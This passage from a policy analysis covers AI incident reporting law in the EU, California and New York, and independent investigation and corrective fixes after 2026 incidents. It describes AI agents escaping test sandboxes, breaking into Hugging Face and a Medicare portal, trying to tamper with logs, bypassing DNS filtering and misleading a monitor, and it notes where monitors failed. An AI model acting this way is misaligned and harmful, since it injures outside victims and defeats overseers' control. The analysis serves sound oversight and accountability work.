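The EU's AI Act contains two of the reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries this risk. California and New York set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

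| Duty | Who receives the report | Deadline | Analysis of causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | A national authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | An investigation after the report |
| EU, Article 55 | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay", which a code of practice turns into 2 to 15 days | A root cause analysis, under the code |
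| California, SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | None |

Both states also require developers to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires an incident report to include only four items: the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies as reportable, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, requires the same four items and defines a reportable incident the same way. The main difference is that California's reporting period starts when the developer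 discovers the incident, while New York's can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened.

The penalties are small relative to a large developer's revenue. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Both states define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine for a first violation would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

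### Does Article 73 apply yet?

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU's AI Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026. But in 2026 an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to most uses on the Act's own list, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already cover, such as lifts and medical devices.

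Article 73 probably does not require anyone to report until December 2027. The delay does not cover Article 73, because it is in a different chapter, but the article applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply yet. A cautious lawyer might still advise a company to report.

The European Commission could settle the question in its guidance. It consulted on a draft in autumn 2025, and Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission had not published it by late July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

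### What kind of root cause analysis?

The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, is the only one of these texts that requires a root cause analysis by name. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have. The analysis must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The company also reports the chain of events and any related patterns it has noticed, such as near misses. If it has not finished the analysis, it can say so in the first report. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

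This describes a barrier analysis reasonably well, but it starts from the model's output. An analysis of the Hugging Face break-in could cover the agents' commands, the unsolved tasks and the missing classifiers without explaining why OpenAI's staff restarted the tests on 7 July. A regulator could ask about that decision, because "what contributed" is broad enough to include it, but a company could also satisfy the wording without interviewing anyone.

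There appears to be no official guidance on how companies should do a root cause analysis. The Commission published a reporting template for these models in November 2025, but it only lists the facts to send. The code has no equivalent of the IAEA's rules on who may lead an investigation or when it can stop.

After reporting an incident, Article 73 requires the provider to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before it tells the authorities, the provider may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Software engineers may find this the hardest part of the article to follow, because they usually restore service first.

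The purposes of the Article 73 duty may also conflict. The aims in the Commission's draft guidance include early warning, accountability, timely corrective measures and public trust (Freshfields, 2025). Wei and Heim found that a single system rarely serves both accountability and learning.

California and New York do not require developers to analyze the causes of incidents, but a developer's own safety framework could make such an analysis compulsory. Large developers must publish a framework that covers how they respond to critical incidents, and they must follow it. A developer that promised a root cause analysis in its framework would therefore break the law by skipping one. This gives developers some reason to keep their promises vague, although New York requires more detail than California.

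### Does anyone have to be hurt?

The EU defines a serious incident by its result. An AI system must directly or indirectly have led to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A near miss does not qualify, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, although the third result can happen without any physical damage.

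California and New York call their version a critical safety incident, and it has four clauses:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results because a catastrophic risk has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
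4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

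Only the fourth clause covers events that have hurt nobody. The first clause is particularly odd because if someone stole a frontier model's weights, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until someone was injured. California's legislature wrote in the same law that timely reports should inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", which is hard to do once the harm has already happened.

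### Would the 2026 break-ins have been reportable?

SB 53 was in force throughout 2026. The RAISE Act was not, but its identical clauses would give the same results.

| Clause | Tests at Anthropic's contractor | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights | No: no known theft of weights and no injury | No, for the same reasons |
| 2. Catastrophic harm | Probably not: known damage was far below the threshold | Probably not, although the agents' attack was the right kind of conduct |
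| 3. Loss of control | No: nobody was injured | No: OpenAI lost control, but nobody was injured |
| 4. Deception | Probably not | Arguable |

The second clause covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" but gives no figure for the harm. Because the law defines a catastrophic risk by its size, the more natural reading seems to be that the risk has materialised only when losses reach that size. A regulator might instead argue that an unsupervised cyberattack was a foreseen catastrophic risk and that any harm from one counts.

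In the contractor's tests, the models found an internet connection that was already open and attacked outsiders, which is different from deceiving Anthropic. The best argument for reporting is that Mythos 5's reasoning about a simulation misled one of Anthropic's monitors, but there is no evidence that the model wrote it to mislead the monitor.

The Hugging Face case is closer and depends on three questions. One is whether the agents deceived OpenAI. An agent can exploit a software flaw to get around a control without deceiving anyone. Some agents also tried to tamper with logs, which is stronger evidence of deception if the logs were OpenAI's but much weaker if they were Hugging Face's.

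Another question is whether the exception for evaluations applies. OpenAI could argue that it switched off safeguards to test how well the agents could attack. The state could reply that the exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, while this test was designed to elicit hacking of assigned targets. The state's reading fits the law's wording better.

The last question is whether the attack demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. About 700 agents cooperating to take over a company's servers looks like good evidence of a dangerous capability, but OpenAI could say that nothing about the attack pointed to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. On the public facts, reporting would have been prudent, but OpenAI could defend a decision not to report.

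OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July. If the event was reportable, California's deadline was 4 August, and New York's rule would have required a report by 23 July. New York's deadline depends on when a company "learns" the facts, which can be long after it has the evidence. Anthropic, for example, had the transcript of its January incident for months before anyone noticed what it showed. Neither state sets a minimum for how thoroughly a developer must look for incidents, though both require large developers to describe how they identify them.

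In the EU, by contrast, duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, in which a model was involved. The Hugging Face break-in fits that description well, and so do at least the worst of the contractor incidents. Article 73 did not apply to any of these events, because they took place before August 2026 and did not involve high-risk systems.

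A company would still have two good arguments against a duty to report:

- **The models were in testing.** The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. At least two of Anthropic's four models were unreleased at the time, and most of the agents at OpenAI ran on an unreleased one. But the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and these tests reached the real world by accident. The code also requires signatories to track incidents over a model's entire lifecycle.
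- **The harm was of the wrong kind.** The Act's definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A company could argue that copying data is not serious harm to property. The January incident may be harder to dismiss, because the model read a person's private information and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

The case for reporting is therefore stronger in the EU than in California. But the Commission could not yet have fined either company under the rules for general-purpose models, because its power to do so began only on 2 August 2026.

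### What the public can see

Reports to California and New York are exempt from public records laws, so outsiders may not learn whether a company filed one. California's first anonymised summary is due from 1 January 2027 and New York's a year later. Until then, there will be little official evidence of how often companies file reports.

Most other countries have less in place for reporting incidents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), a World Internet Conference report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August. Fewer than 30% of them, so at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for incident reporting and near-miss sharing. The report combines the two in a single indicator, so the number of countries that cover near misses could be lower. It could also have missed confidential schemes.

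### Narrow or wide triggers?

California deliberately chose narrow reporting triggers. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, and a California State Assembly committee analysis calls SB 53 much narrower and "very light-touch". Supporters of narrow triggers worry about the burden on companies, which grows when each state has its own rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal briefing, describes New York's 72-hour reporting deadline as part of another unique state standard, in tension with the Trump administration's preference for a single federal law. Both states have partly addressed this concern by letting their agencies accept a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict.

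They also worry about over-reporting. California's office has to review every report a developer sends. If developers had to report every time a model tried and failed to leave a sandbox, the office could fall behind, as NASA has with pilots' reports.

The argument for wide triggers is that regulators should learn about a danger before it hurts someone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, recommended adverse event reporting because even perfectly designed policies cannot prevent every serious harm. It also predicted that this reporting would show where existing regulators could act and where they lacked authority. However, it focused mainly on harm after release, so its argument supports reporting in general more than reporting near misses.

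An intermediate trigger would address much of the concern about the volume of reports. For example, the law could require a developer to report whenever a model in its own training, testing or internal use got into an outsider's system without permission. This rule would have covered both 2026 events without any argument about deception or the $1 billion threshold. Anthropic would have had few reports to file, since its second search found only four such incidents.

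It would still not have covered the warnings at OpenAI in May, when agents reached the internet but had not yet broken into Hugging Face. A duty to report any escape from a closed sandbox would have covered them. The burden of that rule is harder to estimate, because Anthropic also found misconfigured sandboxes on its own systems and has not said how many.

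## Who should investigate, and do the fixes hold?

None of these reporting laws creates a standing body of accident investigators, so the lab where an incident happened usually decides who looks into it. In US transport, the law gives that job to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency independent of the regulators. It investigates civil air accidents and many serious ones on railways, roads and pipelines and at sea. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, its staff of about 400 handle roughly 2,000 aviation cases and 500 others a year.

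### How an air accident investigation works

After an accident, the airline has to preserve the wreckage, recordings and records until the National Transportation Safety Board takes custody of them or releases them. The board's rules of procedure (NTSB, 2022) give its investigators powers that no outside reviewer of an AI lab appears to have had. Investigators can enter the site, copy records of any date, question anyone with relevant knowledge, and issue subpoenas that a federal court will enforce. Only the board decides when and how to test the evidence.

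The board could not do this work alone, so it brings in the companies involved as "parties". An aircraft manufacturer, for example, can send engineers who know the engine. They report to the board's investigators, and the manufacturer should, where practicable, choose people who were not directly involved in the accident. It cannot send lawyers or insurers' representatives. The board can remove a party that withholds information, and any party that reviews its own procedures after the accident must give the board its findings.

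The parties help establish the facts and check the factual reports, but they take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report. They can submit their own view of the cause, which goes into a public file. The board members then debate the final report at a public meeting, where the parties are not allowed to speak to them.

The board looks for probable causes and does not determine blame or liability. US law keeps its final report out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use the investigators' factual reports. The board publishes its recommendations but cannot order anyone to follow them. The Department of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to any recommendation addressed to it.

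Companies can't block a finding by claiming trade secrecy. The board may publish confidential commercial information that it needs to support a key finding, a recommendation or its statement of the cause, but it must give the company at least ten days' notice.

A 1999 RAND study of the board warned of a conflict of interest in the party system, because a manufacturer that helps to find the cause of an accident may later have to defend itself in court over it. Passengers' families cannot be parties, so nobody in the fact-finding has an interest opposed to the manufacturer's.

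### METR at OpenAI and at Anthropic

The closest thing AI has had to such an investigation is the work of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It has made one agreement with OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and another with Anthropic about the four break-ins during its contractor's tests.

| | NTSB | METR at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the investigator | The law | OpenAI | Anthropic |
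| Scope | The board decides | Seven agreed questions, with dates set by OpenAI | The four incidents |
| Staff | Anyone with relevant knowledge, by subpoena if necessary | Nine researchers interviewed in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |
| Records | Investigators can copy or seize them | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages, with other data on request | Wide-ranging, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
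| Time | Often one to two years | Six days on site | Eight weeks, extendable by agreement |
| Control over publication | The board | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the basic terms | Not announced with the agreement |

OpenAI had planned for only two days. On the first two visits, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, they received 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, which overlapped with the first set, and substantially revised their report. If OpenAI had kept to two days, the public would have had a less accurate report and no easy way to know that.

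OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, whereas METR's private report contained over 100. The published report includes a statement on whether the redactions removed anything important, which is a useful safeguard but cannot replace the missing evidence.

METR's staff could not replay the decisions of the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also had too much text to read themselves, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. Sol made errors and sometimes described the agents' conduct too charitably. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

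The terms at Anthropic look better. Anthropic wrote that it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. In October it also gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish assessments from this arrangement, including those of incidents, without prior approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. It is unclear whether these terms also cover the investigation agreed in September.

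METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. The terms were different because METR was checking an argument that the company had already written. METR (2026) saw the full version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers were given five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. They found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion, so a reviewer that depends on a lab's invitation can still criticise the lab.

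A third kind of work, METR's 11-week study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, shows that generous access does not guarantee a report that others can check. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had complete independence to reach its conclusions, but conceded that "we redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that the redactions covered some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

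### Inside knowledge or independence?

Inviting an investigator has advantages. METR's staff were at OpenAI nine days after the company traced the attack to its own agents, and they needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the data had been put together. Without that help, a government agency with a subpoena might have collected the same files and misread them.

The drawback is that an invited investigator may want to be invited again. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of discouraging labs from bringing in outsiders affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. Payment is a smaller problem. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to analyse the transcripts.

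A lab's control over an investigation's scope probably matters more than its control over the report's text, because the lab doesn't need to redact answers to questions that investigators never ask. Six of the seven questions in the OpenAI investigation concerned the models, their instructions and their conduct, and the seventh, which OpenAI added, concerned the test. None covered why staff restarted the tests on 7 July. Anthropic's terms would let METR ask employees that kind of question, but Anthropic has not said whether the investigation will cover managers' decisions.

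Security specialists disagree about how much embedded reviewers can achieve. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security says the arrangement is exactly the oversight people had asked for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs replies that six people cannot audit a frontier lab, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He adds that large banks, which Anthropic used as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners.

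Krell is right about an audit of everything, but an incident investigation is narrower. The NTSB manages with few people because companies' engineers do much of the technical work, and it can rely on them because it controls the analysis. An AI lab could work the same way. Its engineers would explain the logs, outsiders would choose the questions and determine the causes, and the lab could not remove a fact that a finding depended on. Anthropic's October terms come closer to this than OpenAI's August terms did. But neither lab was legally obliged to give METR access, and the next lab to have an incident could decline.

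### Strong and weak fixes

An independent investigation is of little use if the lab responds with a fix that doesn't work. In 2015 the US National Patient Safety Foundation published *RCA²*, a guide for hospitals whose title stands for "root cause analysis and actions". It ranks corrective actions by how little they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. For example, nurses have killed patients by injecting concentrated potassium chloride that they mistook for a harmless solution. A hospital can remind nurses to read the label, which is a weak action, or take the concentrate off the wards, which is a strong one. *RCA²* recommends at least one strong or intermediate action after every analysis.

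The table applies this ranking to some fixes that companies have announced. The guide was written for hospitals, so some placements are debatable.

| Strength | Type of action | Fixes announced |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Remove the hazard, or build in a barrier that works without anyone's attention | OpenAI took the shared package service out of its test environment. Anthropic built a classifier that blocks escape attempts and ends the task. |
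| Intermediate | Add a backup, a software check or a checklist, or reduce the workload | OpenAI promised a second layer of network isolation and wider monitoring. Anthropic asked partners to verify that each test is offline. |
| Weak | Train or remind people, ask for double checks, or write a new rule | Amazon trained staff and required peer review. OpenAI wrote rules for escalating concerns. Anthropic tightened its criteria for dismissing warnings. |

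Labs have announced some strong fixes, mostly for technical faults, but their fixes for people's decisions are mostly rules. Some of these rules could be made stronger. For example, OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts relies on staff to pause the run. If software paused the run by default, it would pause even if a tired engineer forgot the rule.

Retraining a model is hard to place in the ranking because it is a stronger remedy than retraining a person. In a simulation of its worst incident, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. That is a large improvement, but the newer rate is still more than a third of the old one. By comparison, a network barrier that failed once in 100 runs (a hypothetical figure) would prevent 99% of the harm.

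Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Two fixes of the same rank can also perform very differently, so a ranking can help a lab choose a fix, but the lab needs a test to find out whether it works. Anthropic's live monitors worked reliably, and its tests showed that the classifiers used in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two of its three main incidents. But its new offline monitors, which read the model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

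### What hospitals learned

Hospitals have used root cause analysis widely since the 1990s, but the evidence that it prevents recurrence is thin. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 302 analyses from eight years at a large academic medical institution. Investigators had proposed solutions in only 106 of them, 731 in total. The most common types were training (20%), process changes (19.6%) and reinforcing an existing policy (15.2%). Several types of event recurred despite repeated analyses.

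The study covers one institution and has no comparison group, so it can't show how many events would have happened without the analyses. It does show that people can investigate at length and still choose weak remedies. Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern in the Australian state of Victoria, where they graded 1,137 recommendations from 227 analyses. Only 8% of the recommendations were strong, and 72% of the analyses contained no strong recommendation.

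Those two studies examined recommendations rather than patients. In a systematic review of 21 studies, Martin-Delgado, Martínez-García and colleagues (2020) found only two that could partly link root cause analysis to safer care. This may mean the method rarely works, or that few researchers have measured its effects properly. Serious errors are rare in any one hospital, so the effect of even a successful fix is hard to detect.

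In *The problem with root cause analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) draw on experience and earlier research, with no new data, to try to explain the disappointing record. They list eight problems, including the search for a single root cause, poor-quality investigations, reports that managers shape to suit their own interests, badly designed fixes, and hospitals that study their own incidents without learning from each other's. They want to keep the method and improve it.

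AI labs have some of the same problems, but unlike hospitals, they can rerun a failure to test a fix. The hospital evidence is therefore a better guide to how a lab's managers may choose fixes than to how well a technical fix will work.

### How to check a fix

An effectiveness review is a planned check on whether a corrective action worked. It needs a measurable target, a date and a reviewer from outside the team that made the fix. A measurable version of "improve sandbox security" might be: "On 1 March, engineers from another department will try every known route to the internet from 300 randomly chosen sandboxes, and every attempt will fail." If every attempt does fail, the lab can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its sandboxes are open to those routes. If any attempt succeeds, the team reopens the investigation.

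Counting accidents is usually a poor target. Suppose a lab has an average of two serious escapes a year, and they happen independently of one another. If a fix does nothing, the chance of one escape or none in the following year is

e⁻² × (1 + 2) = 0.41

so a useless fix would look successful about two times in five. If a fix really does halve the rate, the chance of still having two or more escapes is 1 − 2e⁻¹, or 26%, and the lab might wrongly abandon it. A year of results can't separate the two cases reliably. Tests and drills produce far more data, and nobody has to wait for an accident.

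A drill can also measure the human part of a fix. An outside reviewer could send the on-call staff 50 alerts over three months, some real and some staged, and record how often they stopped the run in time. The team that wrote the rule should not do this itself, because it knows which alerts are staged and has a reason to want a good result.

### OpenAI's fixes after August

OpenAI has not published an effectiveness review of the changes it announced on 26 August 2026, but a later incident provides a rough test. On 20 September, 25 days later, an agent in a training run got past DNS filtering, which limits the internet addresses a machine can look up, and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and paused all other training, testing and tool use for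 its most capable models.

This is apparently the event David Robinson cited, in which the alarm worked but the automatic shutdown did not. The monitoring did better than in July, but the network barrier also failed. An automatic shutdown would rank as a strong fix if it worked, but it needs regular testing. It is unclear whether OpenAI had tested this one on a live run.

This does not show that the August plan as a whole failed. OpenAI had said some of its tools were still in development and had promised the second layer of isolation for high-risk tests, so this training run may not have had it. If so, the more useful criticism is that OpenAI had not yet extended the fix to other places with the same weakness.

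One event also provides little evidence about whether escapes have become rarer. Better monitoring can raise the number of recorded escapes even when the actual number falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents used to escape ten times a month and staff noticed one escape in ten. If the fixes cut escapes to four a month but staff now notice three-quarters of them, the recorded number rises from one to three. Outsiders could judge the trend only if OpenAI published the number of runs and the share of staged escapes its monitors catch.

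The other case is about how quickly OpenAI finds and reports an intrusion. In June its agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. The access happened before the August fixes, so it can't show whether those fixes keep agents contained.

The delay in reporting is more relevant. OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. If it already knew when it published its plan, the delay was at least 15 days. Anthropic contacted its contractor and the affected organisations three days after identifying its first incidents. OpenAI may have needed time to confirm what the agents had done, or to find the right official. An investigator would ask when staff first had enough evidence to warn Australia, and who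 had to approve the warning. A deadline for telling the victim, with a named person responsible for meeting it, would address this delay more directly than OpenAI's August rules for escalating concerns inside the company.
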